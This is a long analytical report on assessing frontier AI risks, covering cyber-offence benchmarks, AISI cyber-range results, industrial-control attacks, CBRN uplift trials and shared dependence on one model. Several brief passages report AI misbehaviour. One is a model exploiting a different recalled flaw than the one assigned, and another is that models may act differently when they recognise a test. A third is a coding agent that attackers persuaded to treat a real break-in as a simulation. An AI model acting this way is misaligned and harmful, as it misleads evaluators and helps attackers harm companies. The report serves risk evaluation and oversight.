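Anthropic measures how well a model finds flaws by testing it on 1,829 vulnerabilities that others have already published. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, about 150 more than Claude Opus 5.5, which rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. The gain may be specific to this test, since Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) mentions a footnote in which Anthropic rates the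 two models roughly equal on its other cyber evaluations.

Another weakness of testing with published flaws is that the model's training data may describe them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an example from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, but in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled.

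OpenAI therefore built a second version with 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days. Contamination probably inflated the perfect score, but it can't explain how Astra found flaws that nobody had published.

The rules for scoring matter as well. ExploitBench makes five attempts at each flaw and gives full credit if any of them achieves complete control. This suits an attacker who can keep trying. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

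1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges, is stricter. It gives no credit for partial progress, and a second AI model checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. Astra scored 42.4% on it, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Readers would get very different ideas of the model depending on which of the two scores they saw.

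OpenAI also hired Irregular, a company that tests models for offensive cyber abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws, and two suites of simulated attacks.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Work out how 262 compiled programs function without their source code; best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
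| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Exploit flaws in 22 software components like those in OpenAI's own systems, nearly all zero-days | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Reach a security objective on real products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out an attack with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic Challenges, evasion part (Irregular) | Complete short tasks on avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

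FrontierCyber has four difficulty levels. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the top level, "Elite". It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones because the levels are predictions of difficulty, and these were evidently not very accurate. Its failure to solve any Elite challenge is therefore decent evidence, but not proof, of a limit to its abilities.

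The ability to avoid detection stayed the same between the two models, although almost everything else improved sharply. An attacker needs that ability most when a security team is watching.

### Attacks on simulated company networks

A real attack involves many steps, and a model that can do each of them may still lose track of the overall attack. To test this, AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to take many steps to get from a starting point to a goal.

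The oldest test still in use, The Last Ones, is a weakly defended corporate network with about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that a human expert would need around 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

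AISI spent the next months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December 2026. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, separate workstations for administrators and software that monitors for intrusions, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models were told to gain administrator control of the research division's Windows systems. They got no hints, and the designers had planted no route to that goal.

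Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished, and an infrastructure problem ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while one by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

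With so few attempts, even a perfect record leaves some doubt about the true success rate. The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the number of attempts.

| Range | Model | Successes | Plausible true rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
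| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The results may not fully carry over to real companies, because the range differed from a real network in some large ways. No security team watched the range or responded to alarms. AISI switched off one set of Windows protections because it didn't work in the simulation, and also disabled the models' own safeguards. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal services directly, so they started closer to the goal than AISI had intended. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether models can get into a company from outside.

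Other differences make the test understate the models' ability. AISI believes that better tools, more money or a human guide could have improved their performance. The simulated network may also be more secure than many real ones, as Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, but doesn't take the test as proof that a model can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

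The published runs all used OpenAI models, so they don't show how Claude Mythos 5.2 or the best Google model would do.

### Industrial control systems

Power stations, waterworks and factories have control systems, the computers that open valves and start motors, as well as office networks that hold data. An attack on the office network may be expensive, and if it reaches the control systems it can also cut off a city's water. Tests on control systems are the closest to what the Act means by disruption of critical infrastructure, but there are still few of them.

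AISI tests a model's ability to attack industrial control systems with Cooling Tower, a seven-step cyber range (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). An early version of Claude Mythos Preview couldn't complete it in April 2026, although AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks. By May, a later version of the same model had solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, though with so few attempts the true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The improvement came from further work on the same model, without a new release, which supports the Code's rule that further training can call for a new assessment.

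The consultancy Booz Allen tested models on real equipment. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the consultancy's laboratory in Virginia imitates a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. The testers told the models the network's boundaries but gave them no documents about the plant. The models achieved all eight objectives, which included taking control of the arm and moving it. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model found that a single gateway had live connections to 14 industrial devices, so a breach there would reach all of them.

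The models paused for human approval before anything moved, so the test doesn't show what they would have done unsupervised. The result of eight out of eight counts goals reached and is not a success rate over repeated attempts. The models mostly got in with default passwords and the devices' normal functions, as a skilled engineer could have done. Firewalls and local settings slowed them down or blocked individual steps, but the models often found another way. The models added speed, doing in one run what had taken several specialists days.

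A study by the security company Frenos is larger but less realistic. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports 16,980 tests of ten models. The models had to plan attacks on water and electricity systems using information Frenos supplied. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, the best non-American open-weight model in 36.2%, and the best American one in 5.2%. Frenos doesn't name the models, and it acknowledges that some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker wouldn't have. Producing a workable plan is also much less than carrying out an attack. Frenos sells protection for industrial systems, so it has an interest in alarming results.

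Together, these tests make it hard for a provider to argue that control systems are too specialised for its model to attack. They don't yet give a usable estimate of how often an attack on a real grid operator would succeed. A grid has staff, manual overrides and equipment that differs from site to site, and none of these tests includes all three.

### How much a model helps people

In all the tests so far, the model works alone. The Code's entry on cyber offence also covers the help a model could give people, by enabling newcomers to attack and experts to do more damage. Human uplift studies measure this help directly by comparing similar groups of people with and without the model.

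Studies that compare people working with and without a model need many participants. Suppose 10% of 50 beginners break into a test network without a model and 30% of another 50 do so with one (both figures are invented). The difference is 20 percentage points, but with the usual margin of error the true effect could be anywhere between about 5 and 35 points. Recruiting enough experts is even harder, because few are available and their time is expensive. The developer may also have released a better model by the time the study is finished.

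Tests of models working alone partly show how much a model helps beginners. If a model succeeds alone with probability a, and a beginner without help succeeds with probability b, the model raises the beginner's chances by at least a − b, because the beginner can hand over the task. In a network like Zero Energy, b is close to zero and a is close to one. RAND also observed one AI model building on another model's progress on a target, which saved time and money. A beginner could benefit in the same way.

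This shortcut doesn't work for experts, who might steer the model past the points where it fails alone. AISI didn't measure how much the models it tested could help a human attacker on Zero Energy. A provider that relies only on autonomous tests could underestimate what a skilled team would achieve with its model. The Code's rule that testers must match the skill of the likely attackers matters most here.

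All these results share one further uncertainty, which is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Ability and willingness

A model that can break into a network may still refuse to do so. Refusals affect the final risk, and the Systemic Risk Index measures them or something close to them. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) chose 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted them under the Code's four specified risks and ran them on 18 models. Higher scores on the index mean safer behaviour.

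The researchers test each item in several versions. They first use the published wording, but leave those results out of the final score because the model may have seen that wording in training. They then reword the request, change its tone, reframe it or ask the model to reconsider. Finally, they embed the request in an invented work situation with documents and some pressure to get the task done. Two AI models grade most of the free-text answers, and they agree with human graders about as well as the humans agree with each other.

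The index can average all the versions of an item or count only the worst answer. Under the worst-case rule, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Claude Sonnet 5 lost the least, going from 87.9 to 73.1, and the small Llama 3.1 8B lost the most, going from 72.4 to 35.8. The worst case is the better guide to misuse because an attacker needs only one wording that works. But some of the drop would occur even if wording made no difference, because scores vary randomly and the lowest of several is always below their average. Adding more versions lowers it further.

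The index doesn't measure hacking skill. A weak model that agrees to everything gets a poor score, although it could hardly hurt anyone, and a brilliant hacker that usually refuses gets a good one. The dashboard offers a partial correction that combines the safety score s with a measure of general capability c:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The user chooses the weight w, and this choice can reverse the ranking of two models. A capable model might have s = 80 and c = 60, and a weaker one s = 50 and c = 20. With w at zero, the capable model looks safer, by 80 to 50. With w at one half, it scores 57 and the weaker model 63. The first ranking is about behaviour and the second also reflects what bad behaviour could lead to, so neither is wrong. But c is a general score for intelligence, so even the second ranking is only loosely connected to cyber-attacks.

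Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge other limits and do not present the index as a measure of legal compliance. A human checker judged that 83% of a sample of rewritten items still tested the same harm as the original (92% for cyber offence). In a survey of 21 users, almost all understood what the scores meant, but only 10 felt they understood what the scores did not represent. The 18 models also don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2, which have the strongest known cyber abilities.

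### Which models have reached which tier?

Signatories must translate results like these into risk tiers. OpenAI has two for cyber capability, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two capabilities, either of which is enough for a model to reach Critical. The first is finding zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and developing working exploits for them without human help. The second is devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

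GPT-6 Astra became the first model at this level in September 2026. OpenAI also places GPT-6.2 Astra at this level, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. The decisive evidence came from tests by OpenAI's own experts, in which Astra took over a computer through a fully protected browser and gained complete control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

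Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion, finding that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two assessments used different targets, so both could be right. They also show that classification depends heavily on how assessors interpret words such as "many" and "hardened", even though the tier is supposed to be measurable. OpenAI chose the stricter classification, and if that was a mistake, it was a better one than being too lenient. AISI's later results on Zero Energy fit OpenAI's view fairly well.

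Because of this classification, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It trained the model to refuse more reliably, and Astra now rejects 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Additional filters check requests and answers, monitors can stop a task that looks unauthorised, and OpenAI sets tighter limits on accounts it considers risky. At first, only selected testers got the advanced cyber functions, and wider access for defenders was to follow.

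A refusal rate of 91.5% would be weak protection by itself. If someone tried ten such requests and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, there would be a 59% chance that at least one succeeded. This is why OpenAI has several layers of protection and the Code requires companies to test the safeguards they rely on.

The Code requires each set of tiers to include at least one that the model has not reached. If Critical is the highest cyber tier in the framework that OpenAI uses for the Code, OpenAI needs to define a higher one, because Astra has reached Critical.

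Anthropic sells two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone, but filters block high-risk cyber tasks and pass the request to an older, weaker model. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser limits and is mainly for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 has about 60% fewer cyber blocks than the previous version, and considers the safeguards just as robust. OpenAI's arrangement is similar in practice, though the two companies describe their thresholds differently.

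Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy named cyber operations as an area to investigate but set no formal tier for them. Google's 2025 framework had one cyber level, for models that give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional expected harm. Microsoft graded offensive cyber capability in four steps from low to critical. The AI Office therefore can't use these tiers to compare different companies' models, because "critical" at one company may have no equivalent at another.

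Written tiers also leave a lot to judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's latest system card, thezvi complains that the company collects extensive data and then decides by overall impression whether a threshold has been crossed. The complaint is about Anthropic's risk assessments in general, but it could also be made about OpenAI's definition of Critical.

### From capability to risk

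A model that scores well on these tests poses a risk only if somebody wants to attack, can use the model to do it and faces defences too weak to stop them. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. If a model with its safeguards removed could repeat its Zero Energy attack at $168 a run, but succeeded against only one in a hundred real companies (an invented figure), each success would cost about $16,800. A gang that demands ransoms in the hundreds of thousands could easily afford that.

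The number of attackers is harder to predict than the cost. Extortion gangs want money and may avoid causing a blackout because it would draw police attention, but a hostile state may want a blackout. Help Net Security's article on the Booz Allen tests reports that in the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and knocked a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI, but they show that some people have the motive.

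Some attackers already use commercial models. In August 2026, hackers convinced the coding agent Cursor that a break-in was a simulation and used it against seven companies, according to Mediasat's report on the Claude release. The industrial security firm Dragos described an earlier intrusion into several Mexican government organisations in which the attacker relied mainly on Claude. The model identified a water-sector management interface as a possible route to the control systems, but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached them.

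In an estimate of expected loss like the earlier one for power grids, changes in the factors multiply. As an invented example, suppose a new model leads to 50% more attackers, doubles the attempts each of them makes and doubles the chance of success, while the damage per success stays the same. Expected harm rises sixfold, although no single factor more than doubles. If defenders used the same model to fix enough weaknesses to cut that doubled chance of success by two-thirds, expected harm would only double. Tests like those above can help estimate the chance of success and, through the cost of an attempt, the number of attempts, but not the number of attackers.

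Defenders also benefit from these models. Mozilla has worked with Anthropic throughout 2026 to find flaws in the Firefox browser, and one of its engineers says that each round has left fewer and subtler bugs. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used models to look for security mistakes in its own cloud platform. By June 2026, Anthropic had given early access to its strongest cyber model for defensive work to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, up from about 50, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

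In the same article, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks objects that 200 organisations barely matter for a whole industry, and welcomes wider access because defenders could then work as fast as attackers. The counter-argument is that attackers would gain access too, and a single unfixed flaw is enough for them. Boehm also points out that the number of flaws published each year grew from about 6,500 to over 48,000 in a decade, before AI played much of a part. Finding flaws was never the only bottleneck, because someone also has to write and install the fixes.

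How long defenders have to prepare depends partly on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, as reported by The Decoder. AISI considers the seven-month figure, which comes from cyber ranges, weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The NCSC expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. A closed model's safeguards can therefore delay the wider spread of these abilities but probably can't prevent it. Once open models have caught up with Astra, providers of closed models could argue that the risk is no longer specific to the most capable models.

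The NCSC now advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours. A browser maker can come close to that, but a water company with 20-year-old controllers often can't, because installing an update may mean stopping the plant and the manufacturer may no longer provide updates. AI-assisted bug hunting also won't remove default passwords like those in Booz Allen's test plant, which staff at the utility have to change themselves. For critical infrastructure, attackers will probably gain sooner than defenders. A provider that allows for better defences in its risk estimate should count only those that operators have put in place.

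## How are accidents, weapons and failures of essential services assessed?

Testers can let a model attack an isolated network, but they can't let it help someone make a biological weapon or cut off a city's heating. Instead, they test harmless substitutes or single steps and estimate what they can't test. The evidence is best for biology, where researchers have run controlled trials with people. No accepted test exists for accidents with industrial equipment or for failures that hit many operators at once.

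The provider also has less information about these dangers. It can study its own model as closely as it likes, but the harm depends on laboratories, control rooms and backup plans that belong to other people.

### What the Code requires for CBRN risks

Signatories must always assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Samwald and colleagues cover every stage, from designing a weapon to using it. A model can add to the risk by making it much easier for malicious people to get started or by greatly increasing the harm they could do, so the assessment has to cover trained teams as well as amateurs.

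The Code's list of methods includes "proxy evaluations", which replace classified material with a substitute that tests similar knowledge or skills. They are most clearly useful for nuclear weapons, because so much of the relevant knowledge is secret. The trials described below all concern biology, and outsiders have much less evidence on the other three kinds of risk.

In a typical human uplift study, researchers divide participants at random into a group that can use the model and a group that can only search the internet. They then calculate:

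uplift ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and 2 means it doubled the success rate. Exam scores can't replace such a study, because even if a model can answer the questions, a beginner may not know what to ask it or may be unable to do the practical work.

### A trial with 153 beginners

The largest public trial of this kind took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together imitated the work of producing a virus.

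Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the assessors did not know who had used a model. The main measure, chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks.

Four of the 77 model users succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%), an uplift ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the true success rate without a model is 6.6%, the rate with one could be from about 1.6% to 17%. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but it can't distinguish modest help from none.

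Other measures suggest a modest benefit. Model users did better than the other group on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis estimated the ratio for a typical task at about 1.4, but the researchers designed it after the trial and its interval includes 1. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat logs and found that faulty planning was another explanation for the result. Many readers had taken the result as evidence that practical skill is the main barrier, and that text from a chatbot cannot supply it. One task began with planning that could be done entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 model users got this part right, but only 12 of them then succeeded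 in the laboratory, a rate of 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%.

Many of the bad plans came from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A provider therefore can't rely on the 2025 trial when it assesses a model released in late 2026.

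### From uplift to a decision

Models help much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 beginners answered questions and completed coding and other digital tasks from eight benchmarks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that models may help substantially more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. It also suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, trials that test only beginners leave out some of the most worrying users.

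Companies' own trials are usually much smaller than the one by Hong and colleagues. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift. OpenAI's 2024 trial had 100 participants and found mild uplift at most, but did not include laboratory work.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which beginners used either Beam, Reflection's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, to write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The scoring guide listed 14 elements of a workable plan. Reflection acknowledges that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, that one participant's result was an outlier and that the findings are not statistically significant. It still concludes that neither model gives beginners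 material help. The trial can't support this conclusion, because a small study may miss a real effect and comparing two models doesn't show whether either of them helps.

Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 makes some sense because, if anyone can already use Kimi K3, the comparison measures how much Beam adds to the existing danger. A provider needs that measurement to argue that a risk isn't specific to its model.

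Stronger models make the decision harder. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that participants in a virology trial scored 0.27 on average without the model and 0.68 with a version that could act as an agent. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that the model's successor, Mythos 5, could help with known chemical and biological weapons but had not reached the tier for new ones. The company said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

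Anthropic made up for some of this uncertainty with its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Fable 5, the public version, with almost all biology questions blocked. This broad block is safe but imprecise, and the Code's recitals encourage more targeted methods that reduce biological danger without unduly limiting useful medical work, while accepting that these take more technical effort.

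A provider that runs its model on its own servers can see what people ask, but not why. In a case reported in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, a scientist wanted help with a grant proposal for modifying a virus. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the purpose was harmless and blocked the user partly because of attempts to hide the activity. Laboratory managers, suppliers of biological materials and security services are better placed to know who has the necessary equipment and what they are doing with it. Estimating the probability of an attack requires their information as well as the provider's test results.

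### Accidents when a model controls equipment

A model can also endanger the public when nobody intends harm. The Code's list of risk sources includes unreliability, control of physical systems, access to critical infrastructure and the level of human oversight. It also includes models that are hard to explain, that work badly with other AI systems, or that people use for unsuitable tasks.

None of these sources is enough to cause an accident by itself. An unreliable model can't close a valve if it only drafts reports, and even a model that controls valves may be harmless if an engineer checks every command. The provider therefore has to combine the sources to build a scenario. It would start with the equipment the model can reach, choose a plausible error, and work out who or what could stop the error before it hurts anyone.

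A hypothetical district heating company uses an AI agent to adjust its pumps and boilers. On a very cold night, a faulty sensor shows that the network is too hot. The agent turns down the heat in response, and a tired operator approves the change. Pipes freeze, and thousands of homes lose their heating for days.

A simple model of this risk is:

accidents per year = N × e × (1 − c) × (1 − s)

N is the number of decisions the agent makes in a year, and e is the share that contain a dangerous error. Staff catch a share c of the errors, and automatic protection stops a share s of those that staff miss. Suppose the agent makes 50 decisions a day and one in 10,000 contains a dangerous error. If staff catch 95% of the errors and automatic protection stops 90% of the rest, the company can expect an accident about once every 110 years.

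That sounds acceptable for one company, but if 300 companies use the same agent, there will be between two and three accidents a year. If their staff come to trust the agent and catch only 80% of its errors, there will be about 11.

In principle, the provider can measure the error rate, e, in a simulation. But e also depends on the sensors, instructions and tools in the finished product, which another company may have built. Only the operators know c and s, and c will probably change as the staff get used to the agent.

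An experiment described at the start of Gardhouse and colleagues' study of AI agents shows how badly a result can transfer from one setting to another. Anthropic let Claude run a small vending business in its offices, where it lost money at first but did much better after the models and oversight tools were improved. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, the same improved system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Models have improved since these experiments in 2025, and running a vending business differs from controlling a boiler. But a model that performs well in a simulated plant could likewise perform badly when it has to work in 300 real ones.

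No accepted test measures how safely a general-purpose model runs industrial equipment. The control-system tests described in the previous section measure only whether a model can take over a plant when told to. A signatory that includes these accidents in its assessment would have to build its own simulations, preferably with plant operators, and document how they differ from real plants.

### Guidance on AI in industrial control

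The most detailed official advice is for operators rather than model providers. Nine cybersecurity and law enforcement agencies from seven countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a document from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical processes.

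The guidance divides a plant into levels 0 to 5. Sensors and motors are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, systems that supervise processes and whole sites at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. In December 2025, the agencies found that levels 0 to 3 typically used specialised prediction models, while language models were used at levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data exported from the plant.

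This separation offers some protection, because a language model's mistake has to pass through a person or another system before it can move a valve. If customers start to connect a general-purpose model to the lower levels, providers have a sign that the risk has changed and the old assessment may no longer hold.

The agencies advise operators to:

- understand the risks and train their staff
- check whether AI is worth using for the task
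- set up governance and test systems continuously
- build in human oversight and failsafe mechanisms

They also list ways AI can cause trouble in a plant. The first column below gives some of these, and the other columns divide up the evidence an assessment would need.

| Problem | What the model's provider can find out | What only the operator knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model becomes less accurate as conditions change | How it copes with unfamiliar data in tests | When new equipment or processes have changed the plant's data |
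| Poor sensor data | How the model reacts to missing or contradictory readings | Which sensors are old, badly placed or faulty |
| False alarms distract the staff | How often the model raises them in tests | How many alarms the staff already handle |
| Nobody can explain an error | Whether the model's stated reasons match its behaviour | How quickly engineers have to find the cause |
| Staff rely on the AI too much | Which tasks the model is likely to take over | Whether anyone can still run the plant by hand |

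Overreliance is probably the hardest of these to detect, because it grows while everything is going well. In the formula above, it is a slow fall in c that nobody notices until the model makes a serious mistake.

The guidance is voluntary and contains no test that a provider could run on a general-purpose model. The European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems help suppliers decide which control systems must meet the stricter rules, but they don't include a method for assessing the underlying model either.

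### Many operators, one model

The calculation for the 300 heating companies assumes that errors occur independently. If all the companies depend on one model, a bad update or an outage can affect them on the same night.

Suppose 100 hospitals each lose an AI tool on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, an average of one hospital a day loses its tool, and the chance that ten or more do on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 tools depend on the same model and fail only when it does, the average is still one hospital a day. But on three or four days a year, all 100 hospitals lose their tools at once, and neighbouring hospitals can't take each other's patients.

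On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer at once. A provider that had planned only for technical faults and attacks would not have anticipated this shutdown.

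The damage was probably limited, because Anthropic's other models stayed online and the two that disappeared had been on sale for only three days. *Frontier model offline by official order* (Chizhik, 2026) concludes that a customer's own architecture determines whether such an event causes an outage or a smooth switch to another model. The provider usually doesn't know which of the customers it disconnected had a working replacement.

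Financial regulators have studied this kind of dependence more than most. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, received survey answers from 28 authorities for its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Many asked financial firms whether they used AI from outside suppliers, but only a few asked how critical those uses were. The FSB concluded that monitoring was at an early stage and that authorities lacked data.

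In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) found that financial firms apparently made little use of generative AI for critical functions, which would have limited the harm from an outage. It warned that growing use could create critical dependencies. It also warned that some technology companies supply both the models and the infrastructure they run on. A bank that uses two AI products may therefore still depend on one company.

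In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers about the risks of frontier models, especially cyber risk. He asked authorities to support safe model releases, and called for financial firms to be able to recover from disruption and to ensure that their critical suppliers are resilient (FSB, 2026). This evidence comes from finance, and regulators of water, energy or hospitals may know even less about their sectors' dependence on AI.

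### Dependency maps and stress tests

A dependency map shows which essential services rely on which models, including through other companies' products. The FSB suggests indicators of criticality, concentration and substitutability, meaning how easily a firm could replace a supplier. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, summarises practical steps such as recording the share of AI systems that come from outside suppliers, keeping registers of critical services and monitoring incidents at those suppliers.

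Such a map can produce a rough estimate of the service that a region would lose if a model failed:

loss = sum over all operators of s × d × (1 − f)

Here, s is an operator's share of the regional service, d is the share of its work that stops without the model, and f is the share of the stopped work that its fallback can restore. The table uses four invented hospital groups.

| Hospital group | Share of patients (s) | Model behind its tools | Work that stops (d) | Restored by fallback (f) | Regional loss |
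| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 40% | Model M | 50% | 80% | 4% |
| East | 30% | Model M | 60% | 25% | 13.5% |
| South | 20% | Model N | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| West | 10% | None | 0% | – | 0% |

A failure of Model M would remove 17.5% of the region's hospital care, and a failure of Model N would remove 5%. North is the largest group, but East accounts for most of the loss because its fallback is weak. If East's fallback is another company's product that also runs on Model M, it would restore nothing, and the total loss would rise to 22%.

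East might not know this, since suppliers don't always tell customers which model they use. The provider of Model M may know that it sells to both suppliers, but not that one hospital group uses them as backup for each other. A public authority could find out by asking everyone involved. It would also have to look across sectors, because infrastructure in different sectors is increasingly interdependent, as the European Union directive on critical entities recognises.

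A map's accuracy depends on the estimates of d and f, which a stress test can check. In banking, a supervisor gives several banks the same bad scenario, and each bank works out how it would be affected. An authority could run a similar test for AI by asking operators to work without a model for three days, at an hour's notice. It would measure how much of the service continues and when staff reach their limit.

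A test in which the model stays online but gives wrong answers would be more revealing. Everyone knows that they need the fallback after an outage, but a hospital might follow bad advice from a faulty update for days before anybody notices. Testers could insert known errors into a training copy of the system and record how long the staff take to find them.

Providers can do part of this work themselves. Before an update, they could run a fixed set of cases supplied by operators and look for new errors. They could keep the previous version available so that customers can return to it. The Code doesn't specifically require maps, shared stress tests or a minimum period for keeping old versions. There is also no agreed level of dependence at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

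### What providers have published

No provider appears to have published an assessment of infrastructure risk that goes beyond cyber-attacks. Anthropic's public compliance framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. On its *Voluntary Commitments* page, Anthropic describes this as its framework for California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, and for other regulatory requirements. A model that deliberately damaged a power station could come under sabotage or loss of control, but an accidental misreading of a sensor, or an outage at hundreds of hospitals, doesn't fit any of the four categories.

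Some developers have published even less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared eight developers with the Code and listed safety frameworks for five of them, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

Companies may have done assessments that they haven't published. A signatory must describe in its Model Report how it looked for risks beyond the four specified ones, so the AI Office should see whether the company considered accidents and why it left them out. The public may never see that explanation, because signatories have to publish only a summary of the report, as with their Frameworks.

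### Closing the gap between provider and operator

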